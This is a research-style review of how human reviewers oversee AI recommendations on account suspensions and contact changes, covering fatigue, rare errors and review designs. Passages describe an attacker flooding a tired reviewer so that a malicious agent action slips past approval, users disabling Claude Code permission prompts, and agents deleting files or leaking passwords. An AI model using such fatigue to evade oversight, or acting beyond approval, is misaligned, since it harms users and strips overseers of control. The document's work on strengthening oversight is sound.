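| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly fewer than without help |

Search results without the selected quotations made no significant difference, so finding the relevant passages was probably the most useful part of the AI's work. A short debate in which the AI argued for opposite verdicts also made no significant difference.

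The researchers then let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and had people who saw the quotations judge the rest by majority vote. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when people worked without the quotations and 87.7% for the AI alone. The result is an exception to the meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

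In a later round, however, people from the same pool had more practice and were more accurate on their own. The quotations no longer helped them significantly, and a display with the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate. Professional reviewers have much more practice than these participants, so selected evidence may not raise their accuracy, and a prominent verdict could lower it.

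A company can't completely hide the verdict from its reviewers, because anyone who finds an account in the suspension queue knows that the software flagged it. Even if the company leaves out the score and the argument, the software's choice of evidence may still mislead them. For the phone seller, the software might select a dozen identical listings and omit the delivery receipts.

### Why some displays work better than others

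The more successful displays made the AI's work easy to check. Moderators could read the sentence around a marked word, video reviewers could watch the proposed segment, and fact-checkers could read the quotation. The law school questions contained everything people needed to check the explanation. But someone predicting a student's grade from a few personal details has almost no way to tell whether a plausible explanation is right.

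But people do not always use an easy check. Participants in the used-car experiment had the photographs in front of them, and the students in Skitka's flight simulator had gauges that were always right. The Snapchat moderators may have done better because judging the post was their whole task and the marks were part of it. They did not have to look elsewhere for the evidence or weigh it against a separate verdict.

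A company shouldn't choose a display because reviewers like it or finish faster with it. In the experiments by Marusich and Shi, accuracy barely changed even though people apparently caught fewer errors. The company can detect such a drop by testing each display with seeded cases, which contain errors planted on purpose.

### Photographs for a doctor

Better presentation cannot help when the case file lacks the deciding fact. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed an infection in his toddler's groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. His phone copied the photographs to his Google account, where software flagged them. A human reviewer judged them to be child sexual abuse material, and Google disabled the account and reported him.

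Kashmir Hill described the case in the *New York Times* in August 2022. The police had investigated the father and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account. He lost his email, contacts, photographs and Google-supplied phone number. Google told Hill that its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness in the photographs. It also said a later search of the account had found a video it considered problematic, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman.

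The reviewer may have agreed with the software without over-relying on it, because someone who saw the photographs without an AI recommendation might have made the same decision. Marking the suspicious part of the image would only have drawn attention to what made it look incriminating. The important evidence was the nurse's request, which was not in the image.

Putting private medical messages into every case file would expose many innocent people's secrets to strangers. A company could instead ask the user for an explanation and supporting documents before permanently closing the account. An abuser could invent a medical reason, so the reviewer would need something to verify, such as confirmation from the clinic. This evidence would help only if the reviewer had the authority to act on it. In this case, even the result of a police investigation did not change Google's decision.

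### Harmless steps in a dangerous order

Sometimes the company has all the evidence but shows the reviewer only one piece at a time. This may be the case in Meta's example of an account takeover in which each of the three steps looked harmless. Meta uses the example to show what AI can do that a reviewer cannot. But if the AI had all three events and the reviewer saw them one by one, the AI's advantage may have come from seeing them together, not from being better at interpreting them. Meta does not say whether a person who saw the whole sequence would also have recognised the takeover.

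A timeline would show reviewers when a login from a new place is followed by a password change. It would also produce false alarms, because an owner who loses a phone on holiday may do both for good reason. The sequence is therefore a reason to ask for stronger proof of identity, not to refuse the request outright.

Meta gives a similar example of a fake website for a sporting goods shop. The AI detected a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. A reviewer who saw only the advertisement might recognise the logo and approve it. The reviewer would also need the full web address and the shop's usual prices to judge the three signs together.

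### What should the case file contain?

Some of these items have much better support than others. For a suspension, the best evidence is about how posts and videos are displayed, and none of it comes from decisions about whole accounts.

| In the case file for a suspension | Support |
|---|---|
| The post or video, with the relevant words or moments marked | Tested on professional moderators: faster decisions on text, more accurate ones on video |
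| Selected evidence with links to the originals, but no score beside it | Borrowed from fact-checking, where the benefit faded with practice, and from fraud analysts, who were most accurate without a score |
| Reasons against suspension as well as for it | Borrowed from the reporting of illegal posts: more AI errors corrected, but slower decisions |
| Each earlier violation that counts towards the suspension, with the original post | Borrowed from the child-welfare hotline, where screeners could consult the family's records |
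| The user's explanation and documents | Untested, but cases such as the father's show the need |

Reviewers need a different case file for a change of contact details, because they mainly have to determine who is requesting the change. The recommended contents are based on incidents and reasoning, not on experiments with reviewers.

| In the case file for a contact-detail change | Support |
|---|---|
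| The old and new details side by side, with the date each was added | Untested, but the comparison would have exposed the wrongful Instagram resets |
| A single timeline of logins, locations, password changes and profile edits | Untested, but Meta's takeover example shows the need |
| The method and result of each identity check, not just the word "verified" | Untested, but pre-filled answers went with fewer corrections in the experiment by Shi and colleagues |
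| Any reply from the owner through the old contact details | Untested, but an objection from the owner would be a strong reason to stop the change |
| The requester's own words, separate from the AI's summary | Untested |

The dates matter because a thief who already has access may add a new email address and wait a few days before using it to request another change. The address on the request would then match the one on the account, but the reviewer could see that it had been added less than a week earlier.

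Reviewers should be especially wary of an AI system's argument for changing contact details, because much of it may come from the person making the request. If an impostor writes that she lost her phone while travelling, the AI may turn her story into a sensible-sounding reason to approve the change. The AI's summary could accurately report what she wrote and still contain no evidence that she owns the account.

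A reviewer with 18 seconds per case, the average for the Snapchat moderators, could not read everything in either table. For a contact-detail change, the company could put the timeline and the address comparison at the top, since both take a few seconds to read. This is harder to do for suspensions, because the item that clears an honest user may be one delivery receipt among hundreds of messages.

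## How do volume, time pressure and rare errors affect reviewers?

Even with a good case file, reviewers may miss errors because errors are so rare that reviewers stop expecting them, because they have only seconds for each case, or because they have already approved hundreds of similar requests. A busy queue can have all three problems at once, but they need different solutions. Hiring more reviewers, for example, would give each of them more time but would not make errors more common.

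Most of the evidence comes from other tasks, such as looking for letters on a screen, reading mammograms and approving the actions of AI agents.

### Rare errors

People who search for something that seldom appears often miss it when it does. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later work that found the same problem among trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

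Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms with known results, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. Even with these additions, only about 1% of the mammograms in the workflow showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session and missed 12%. In that session, all six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

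The two settings differed in the number of cancers, and the radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment. But Evans and colleagues point out that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% of healthy cases, compared with 27% in the laboratory), though this difference may be due to chance. The difference fits the usual explanation that people who expect few targets want stronger evidence before reporting one. Reviewers who expect few AI errors would therefore reject fewer recommendations, both wrong and correct.

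When reviewers override fewer recommendations, the total number of errors can fall while the number of honest users harmed rises. In the earlier example where 1% of 10,000 suspensions were wrong, reviewers caught 40 of the 100 errors and blocked 198 correct suspensions. Suppose the rarity of errors cut their catch rate from 40% to 25% and their false override rate from 2% to 1%. Total errors after review would fall from 258 to 174, but 75 honest users would remain suspended instead of 60.

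The hospital experiment also used seeded cases successfully, since no radiologist in the clinic reported recognising one. A company that copies the method needs to add its seeded errors slowly. If 100 of a day's 10,000 recommendations are wrong and the company inserts another 400 wrong ones, errors become almost five times as common, and reviewers may catch a larger share of them than on a normal day.

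An error can also be rare because of its type. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer might keep catching the jokes that the model mistakes for threats every day, but miss the occasional case where a hijacker, not the user, broke the rules. Missing the hijacking cases would hardly change the catch rate for the whole queue, because there are so few of them.

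Some of these misses may be lapses of attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that were present in either 10% or 50% of images. Their paper's title gives their main explanation: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Mind wandering could explain why extra time does not necessarily help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues once forced people to respond more slowly, but this did not improve their detection of rare targets.

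### Can a better model make reviewers worse?

The more accurate an AI system is, the fewer mistakes its reviewers have to find. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) tested whether reviewers are less likely to notice mistakes when they are rarer. In one experiment, 208 online workers looked for a perfect letter T among similar shapes. A simulated AI system drew a box around the shape it had supposedly identified as a T. The system was right in between 50% and 95% of the images, depending on the group.

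The error most like a wrongful suspension was a box around the wrong shape in an image with no T. People could catch this error just by looking inside the box. Almost everyone did when the AI was right half the time, but people whose AI was right 95% of the time missed significantly more of these errors. Each of them saw only two such errors, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy may matter too. In the group whose AI was right half the time, those who guessed its accuracy correctly gave the right answer on 85% of the images the AI got wrong. Those who thought it was more accurate than it was did so on 67%. Overconfidence in the AI may have made them search less carefully, or they may have overestimated it because they had missed its errors. If overconfidence was the cause, telling reviewers that a model is 99% accurate may lower their catch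 rate, especially if the model does much worse on the doubtful cases in the review queue.

Matzen and colleagues did not consistently get the same result in three later experiments with workers who had a less selective qualification. In one, people seemed to notice fewer errors as the AI improved, but the differences could have been due to chance. In the other two, people were sometimes better at spotting wrongly placed boxes when the AI was more accurate. These workers had little reason to try hard, and many performed poorly throughout. A better model can therefore lower the catch rate, but may not always do so.

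Even if the catch rate falls, users may still be better off with the more accurate model. In the earlier example where 5% of recommendations were wrong, 300 honest users remained suspended after review. If the model improved until only 1% were wrong and the catch rate halved to 20%, that number would fall to 80. In the letter experiment, too, people's overall accuracy rose from 87% with the least accurate AI to 97% with the most accurate. But the company would be wrong to assume that its reviewers still protect users as much as they did with the old model.

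### How many seconds does each case get?

The average time available for a case follows from the size of the queue and the number of reviewers:

seconds per case = reviewers × working seconds per reviewer / cases

Suppose 20 reviewers each spend six hours a day on cases, after breaks, meetings and training. If 10,000 cases arrive each day, they can spend an average of 43 seconds on each. If the number of cases doubles, they must either work twice as fast or let the queue grow by 10,000 cases a day.

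The table shows how many reviewers the company would need for 10,000 cases a day at different speeds.

| Time per case | Cases per reviewer per day | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 18,000 | 1 |
| 18 seconds | 1,200 | 9 |
| 3 minutes | 120 | 84 |
| 10 minutes | 36 | 278 |

In the experiment with marked words, Snapchat moderators took about 18 seconds on average to judge each short post. Reading months of an account's history takes much longer.

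In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors working for the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had picked out claims where the treatment did not match the diagnosis, and a former Cigna doctor described rejecting 50 at a time. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the process helped it pay for routine tests faster and did not deny anyone care because it took place after the treatment.

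A doctor cannot read a patient's records in 1.2 seconds. If the figure is right, the doctors were mostly signing the software's list and could have caught very few of its errors. The figure does not establish how many of the rejections were wrong, since a simple rule about mismatched codes could be fairly accurate.

Large platforms may have more time than this for each decision. TikTok's software made roughly 105 million removals in the EU in the second half of 2025, and the company had 3,738 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2026. If that many people each worked 800 hours in six months and only checked automated removals, they would have about 100 seconds for each. The actual time would be much shorter because moderators also handle user reports, appeals and posts the software is unsure about, and a German speaker cannot easily check a Greek video.

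An average also doesn't show how reviewers divide their time. The 20 reviewers in the example could spend 20 seconds on each of 9,000 obvious cases and still have more than four minutes for each of the other 1,000. This would be sensible if they could reliably recognise the obvious cases. The phone seller would probably look like an obvious scammer because of her dozens of identical listings, so her case would get 20 seconds.

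In *Looks Fine to Me*, a programming experiment, 36 people used an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They spent longer on tasks where they recognised it, at 10.8 minutes on average, than on those where they missed it, at 5.8 minutes.

This does not prove that more time would have raised people's catch rate, because fixing a defect takes time and someone who suspects a problem will look for longer. How people used the time also mattered. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did some checking beyond what the researchers required, but often their tests could not have exposed the defect. A reviewer could likewise spend five minutes rereading the phone seller's listings without opening her buyers' messages.

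### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means approving requests with less scrutiny as they pile up. Much of the recent data on it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which by default used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. These users were supervising an agent in their own work, so their task was related to a reviewer's but different.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. But when the agent presented a plan for approval, users rejected 39%. This suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to yet another command. However, most commands are probably safe, and users may reject a plan just to ask for changes, so these rates do not measure how many dangerous commands users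 missed.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the company was measuring. At some point in each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

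Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had no files of their own to lose. A person protecting a company's database would probably be more careful, but the testers' catch rate was so low that this person could do much better and still miss a lot.

Fatigue may not fully explain the fall from 17% to 5%. Each dangerous command appeared in a different tester's session, and the people who got through more than 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. They had also seen 50 harmless requests in a row, so they had good reason to think dangerous ones were rare. A company could partly separate fatigue from rarity by comparing its reviewers' catch rate just before and just after a break, because a break should reduce fatigue without making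 errors more common.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It let 116 through, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. If the testers had also reviewed everything the check allowed and made the same decisions, the catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The few dangerous commands the testers refused were mostly ones the check also blocked. A reviewer of account changes adds more protection by catching errors the software tends to miss, even if the reviewer's overall catch rate is low.

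Many users eventually stop reviewing some or all requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about a certain kind of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with all requests turned off. A company's reviewers usually cannot switch off their queue, but they can skip review in a similar way if the software lets them approve 50 cases with one click.

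Turning off approval requests can have serious consequences. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing file access, including cases where agents deleted personal documents or leaked passwords. Some reports described weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. They found problems with user review in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request did not tell the user enough to make an informed decision. A few reports had both problems.

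For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the file may contain any instructions. Even a careful, rested user with plenty of time could not tell from the request what they were approving, because it does not show the file's contents.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the 80 cases largely to the burden of answering hundreds of requests, although some users may have wanted the agent to work faster. Their collection also cannot show how often approval fails, because people report lost files much more readily than sessions in which nothing went wrong, and nobody knows how many dangerous actions users stopped during the same period.

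### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

If each review makes the next one less careful, sending more cases to a reviewer can reduce safety. Turan (2026) explored this with a simulated reviewer in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the simulation, an AI system gives each of a programming agent's actions a risk score, allows those that score below a threshold, and sends the rest to the reviewer.

The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases, the capacity *C*. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each case, until it reaches 20%. For *n* cases already reviewed, the chance is

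*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, 60% of dangerous actions after 45 cases and only 20% after 65. Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, with these results:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
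| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer who is sent every action uses up attention on harmless ones and is then too tired to catch the dangerous ones. If too few actions are sent, the software allows dangerous ones that a fresh reviewer would have stopped.

This simulation involved no real people. Turan stresses that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, and proposes a study with people to measure how fast their accuracy falls. If it fell much more slowly, or recovered after a short break, sending reviewers everything might be safest. About two thirds of the actions in the test were also risky enough to need approval or blocking, whereas in a review queue perhaps one recommendation in twenty is wrong. The 64% and 72% therefore don't show what share of account changes a company should send to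 its reviewers.

The simulation is more useful for showing that a company cannot choose its threshold from the model's accuracy alone. The review band calculated at the start, from 0.80 to 0.99, was based on a reviewer who never makes mistakes. If widening the band makes reviewers less careful with every case, each extra review also adds to the errors they miss elsewhere in the queue.

An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones, as Turan did in another simulation. When the software sent 88% of the harmless actions for review, adding 50 of them gave the attack a 40% chance of getting past the tired reviewer. When it sent only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100. By analogy, a thief could flood the support queue with ordinary requests for other accounts before trying to take over a valuable one. This result also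 depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, so it isn't evidence that such attacks work on account reviewers.

### When is less checking reasonable?

Reviewers sometimes choose to check a case less closely. *Looks Fine to Me* reports interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI, held before its programming experiment. The users said they checked important work more thoroughly and spent less effort when little was at stake, when they were short of time or when the AI had already done well. Some did this deliberately and valued the time it saved. Others realised only afterwards that they had accepted something without properly checking it, for example when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

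A reviewer may be using time well by spending five seconds on a day-old account that has sent 1,000 identical messages and five minutes on a shop with a ten-year history. A fall in average review time does not show whether a company's reviewers have become careless or better at recognising easy cases. The company would need to compare how often they catch errors on accounts where a mistake does little harm and on accounts where it does a great deal.

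The people interviewed were mostly judging the stakes of their own work, whereas a reviewer decides about someone else's account. A wrongful suspension that costs the phone seller her income may have no consequences for the reviewer. If the company measures reviewers by how many cases they complete, it can be reasonable for them to skip reading a case file, even though that is bad for the seller.

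It is also risky for reviewers to check less because the AI has been right before, especially for suspensions, where they rarely learn of its mistakes. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure. They fixed only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came between the obvious failure and the hidden defect. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that people's caution after seeing an error can fade quickly.

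## Which changes to the review step have been shown to help?

In experiments, several changes to the review step have helped people catch more errors, but most also had drawbacks, such as more false alarms, slower work or annoyed users. The experiments used comments, X-rays, mock trials and searches for letters on a screen, so they are only a rough guide to how well the same changes would work for suspensions or password resets.

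### Choosing where the AI may act alone

A company can give its reviewers more time by not sending them the cases its model handles well. One way to do this is conditional delegation, in which people decide in advance which kinds of case they trust the model with. The model acts alone on those, and the company handles the rest another way, such as by sending them to reviewers. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on 240 crowdworkers, who wrote rules for finding abusive comments.

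Participants searched for a word, read comments that contained it and saw the model's verdict on each. If the verdicts looked reliable, they added the word to a list. The software then reported a comment only if it contained a listed word and the model judged it abusive. A comparison group wrote keyword rules, which reported every comment containing the keyword. The model was good at telling whether the word "you" was part of a personal attack, though "you" would be useless as a keyword rule.

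On Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, these rules were more precise than keyword rules or the model alone, meaning that a larger share of the comments they reported were abusive. On Reddit comments, where the model was much weaker, the rules were more precise than the model alone but not more precise than keyword rules. Participants who also saw a list of the words the model relied on most wrote rules faster, but their reports on Reddit were less precise. Lai and colleagues did not try to find every abusive comment, and their system ignored those the rules did not cover.

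A platform could use the same method to let its model suspend day-old accounts that send identical messages without human review. Suppose these suspensions make up 8,000 of the 10,000 recommendations in the earlier example, and 1% of them are wrong. The other 2,000 recommendations then contain 420 of the 500 errors. The 20 reviewers could spend 216 seconds on each of these cases instead of 43, and about one in five would be wrong. If reviewers still caught 40% of errors and rejected 2% of correct recommendations, total errors would fall from 490 to 364.

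However, 332 honest users would remain suspended, compared with 300 when reviewers saw everything, because nobody would look at the 80 wrongful suspensions in the delegated group. To bring the total back to 300, reviewers would need to catch about 48% of the errors they still saw. They might manage this, since they would have more time for each case and errors would be more frequent among the cases they reviewed. The company would also have to recheck its rules as scammers changed their methods, for example by having reviewers examine a random sample of the automatic suspensions.

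### Asking several people about disputed cases

Venire, a system Koshy and colleagues built for Reddit moderators, sends some cases to additional moderators. It uses each moderator's past decisions to predict how the whole team would vote on a new comment. In the version that worked best, a case went to a panel if the first moderator's decision differed from the predicted majority. A second moderator then voted, and a third broke any tie. Moderators could not see earlier votes before casting their own.

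Koshy and colleagues used existing ratings of how toxic comments were to simulate sending only some cases to a panel. When just over 30% of cases went to a panel, the decisions matched the majority view almost as often as when every case did. In a more realistic test, crowdworkers applied a Reddit forum's rule against rudeness, and about 60% of cases had to go to a panel to get the same result.

Each panel adds one review if the first two reviewers agree and two if they don't. Using panels for 30% of cases would therefore add an average of 0.3 to 0.6 reviews per case, and using them for 60% would add 0.6 to 1.2.

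Sending the most controversial cases to panels did little to improve consistency. When opinion is almost evenly divided, another voter is nearly as likely to side with the minority as with the majority.

The simulations measured agreement with the majority, which can be wrong. Panels are therefore better suited to judgements about rules, such as whether a post is hateful enough for a strike, than to finding out who is asking for a password reset.

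### Passing chats to staff

Customer service companies also divide work between AI and people, but the figures they publish may not show whether they divide it well. Yaw (2026), in *When WordPress.com Support Knows It's Time for a Human*, reports that about one in four of the website host's support chats ends with a person, and that the AI assistant suggests half of these handoffs.

These figures, like an approval rate, do not measure how many of the other 750 customers needed a person, or how many of the 250 did not. WordPress.com could estimate how many of the 750 needed one by having staff reread a random sample of the chats that the assistant handled alone.

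Letting customers choose when to speak to staff can help correct wrongful refusals but not wrongful approvals, because an impostor who has just received a password reset won't ask to speak to anyone.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers can also give their own decision before seeing the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

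Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such devices, including a delay before the AI's suggestion appeared. They analysed the answers of 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the questions.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing device |
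|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing devices recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost when they saw wrong advice. But overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people who used the devices did slightly worse when the AI was right. They also found the system more complex. The more participants liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong, so a company that lets its reviewers choose the design they like best may catch fewer errors.

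*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters when reviewers see the AI's answer. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked X-rays of animals for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and the other eight recorded their own before seeing the AI's. When the AI reported a finding, the first group agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the second group.

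Radiologists who saw the AI's answer immediately were 91% accurate overall, compared with 90% for those who decided before seeing it. On the findings experts were most likely to agree on, deciding first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. If these small differences are real, deciding first improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time.

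Deciding first did not measurably slow the radiologists, who spent about 190 seconds per image on average in both groups. But those who decided first felt more slowed down by the AI than the other group did, and found its advice useful for fewer images (17% versus 36%). They changed only 70 of their 10,560 initial answers after seeing the AI's. Hardly using the advice protects people from its errors, but it means they gain little when the advice is right.

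The order also mattered less for findings that needed urgent care. When the AI reported one of these, 67% of the radiologists who saw its answer from the start agreed with it, compared with 65% of those who decided first. Radiologists may have examined serious findings carefully regardless of the order. If reviewers already take great care over permanent bans, having them decide before they see the AI's recommendation might help more with minor penalties.

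In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 members of the public judged from witness statements how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A supposed AI system gave the wrong answer in the last case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

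But the benefit mostly disappeared once the people who had judged first also saw the wrong assessment. Their accuracy fell to 43%. The other group's accuracy at the same stage was 34%, and the difference may be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's wrong answer outright. Many others settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong. A reviewer might compromise in the same way by giving an innocent user a short suspension instead of a permanent ban.

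Deciding before seeing the AI's assessment makes people less accurate when the AI is right. In the two cases where the AI's assessments were correct, 63% of the people who saw them before deciding judged both defendants correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not yet seen them.

Other experiments have had mixed results on whether it matters if people give their judgement before or after seeing the AI's. In one by Green and Chen, cited by Agudo and colleagues, people predicted what defendants would do before trial, and those who judged both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment were the most accurate. But Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found no significant difference between the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. Clinicians diagnosed 85% of cases correctly when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first,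 compared with 75% with their usual resources. The AI alone scored 90%. After both had given an opinion, the AI also summarised where they agreed and disagreed, so the trial tested more than a change of order.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, kidney specialists included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases with the AI's help and 37.2% without it. The AI alone did so in 77.1% of cases and rarely led the specialists to abandon a correct answer, so they seem to have missed more diagnoses by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

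A company could record the reviewer's independent decision, compare it with the AI's recommendation and send any disagreement to someone else instead of asking the reviewer to reconsider. This would preserve the independent judgement that Agudo's participants lost, but every disagreement would need a second reviewer.

### Planting errors and giving feedback

Seeded cases can train reviewers as well as measure their catch rate. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted it. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the technique makes threats seem more common and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get.

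*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a controlled test of the method. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and a T appeared in 10% of the images. In some sessions, the researchers added 50 images containing a T to 250 ordinary ones and told the students after each added image where the T was. In those sessions, students found significantly more of the Ts in the ordinary images without raising more false alarms, but they took about 8% longer to decide that an ordinary image contained no T.

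A later experiment suggests that the added images helped by making Ts seem more common, not through the feedback itself. This may explain why feedback had a different effect in *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of people who check identity documents. When fake documents were rare, feedback did not correct the tendency to miss them and may have made it worse. Feedback on ordinary cases mostly confirms that errors are rare, so a company would also need to add errors to the cases being reviewed.

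The added errors must resemble the ones reviewers need to find. When students looked for both Ts and Os, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the added images. Reviewers who practise on jokes mistaken for threats may therefore get no better at noticing that a hijacker, rather than the account's owner, broke the rules.

Each student saw only about 650 images, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit would last for months. If the benefit depends on errors seeming common, it will probably fade once the company stops adding errors to the queue. Suppose 100 of a day's 10,000 recommendations are wrong. Raising the share of errors to 10% would mean adding 1,000 wrong recommendations a day. At 43 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 12 hours, or the working day of two reviewers.

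Reviewers might also start rejecting more correct recommendations. The students did not, but they were judging whether an image contained a T, which has a clear answer. Whether an account is a scam is often less obvious, and a reviewer who expects one case in ten to be wrong may give actual scammers the benefit of the doubt. The company should measure the false override rate before and after it begins adding errors.

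### When does a second reviewer help?

Adding a second crew member did not help the students in Skitka's flight simulator. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, notes that aviation researchers suspected social loafing, where people try less hard because someone else is doing the same job. In one simulated chemical plant, two people together checked no more of the automated system's decisions than one person alone.

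Pairs found many more targets than individuals in Cymek's own experiment, where the two people worked one after the other and could not see each other's results. Participants searched 320 images for a letter that appeared in 10% of them. People working alone found 40% of the letters, while pairs found 71% between them. If each member of a pair had independently found 40%, the pair would have found about 64%. Pairs also raised an average of 3.0 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for individuals.

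In a second experiment, the second inspector could see marks that supposedly came from the first. Second inspectors spent less time searching than first inspectors, but pairs still found more letters than individuals. The marks actually came from a script that imitated a highly reliable partner, so the experiment does not show what happens when the first inspector is often wrong.

Breast cancer screening provides evidence from real work. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the mammograms of 1.1 million women in England. Two specialists examined each woman's mammograms. Among women attending their first screening, when the first specialist wanted further tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the first decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first specialist saw no need for further tests, hiding the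 decision made almost no difference.

Screening centres that hid the first specialist's decision from the second called back fewer healthy women, with no clear change in the number of cancers found. But the centres were not randomly assigned, and their first specialists, who had no earlier decision to see, also called back fewer women. Something else about the centres may therefore explain part of the difference.

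A second reviewer can add many false alarms, even when working independently. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports on 99,013 screenings in which a second radiologist worked without seeing the first one's decision. The second radiologist raised the number of cancers found from 616 to 698 and the number of healthy women called back from 2,312 to 2,842, which is more than six additional false alarms for each additional cancer.

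The result depends on how the company combines the two decisions. In the earlier example with 500 wrongful suspensions among 10,000 recommendations, suppose each reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%, and their mistakes are independent:

| Who can stop a suspension | Wrongful suspensions stopped | Correct suspensions blocked | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 200 | 190 | 490 |
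| Either of two reviewers | 320 | 376 | 556 |
| Two reviewers who must agree | 80 | 4 | 424 |
| Two reviewers, with a third settling disagreements | 176 | 11 | 335 |

Letting either reviewer stop a suspension protects the largest number of honest users, but it leaves so many scammers active that total errors are higher than with no review. Using a third reviewer to settle disagreements produces the fewest errors, but it requires about 20,600 reviews instead of 10,000.

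Two reviewers of the same change are usually not fully independent, because they share a case file and have both seen the AI's recommendation. A second reviewer probably helps most when they haven't seen that recommendation or have evidence the first reviewer lacked.

### Changes that need less vigilance

Some safeguards work even if no reviewer notices a mistake. The simplest is a fixed rule for a fact that software can check, such as the address check that Meta introduced after the Instagram takeovers. But a bug in such a rule can affect thousands of accounts at once.

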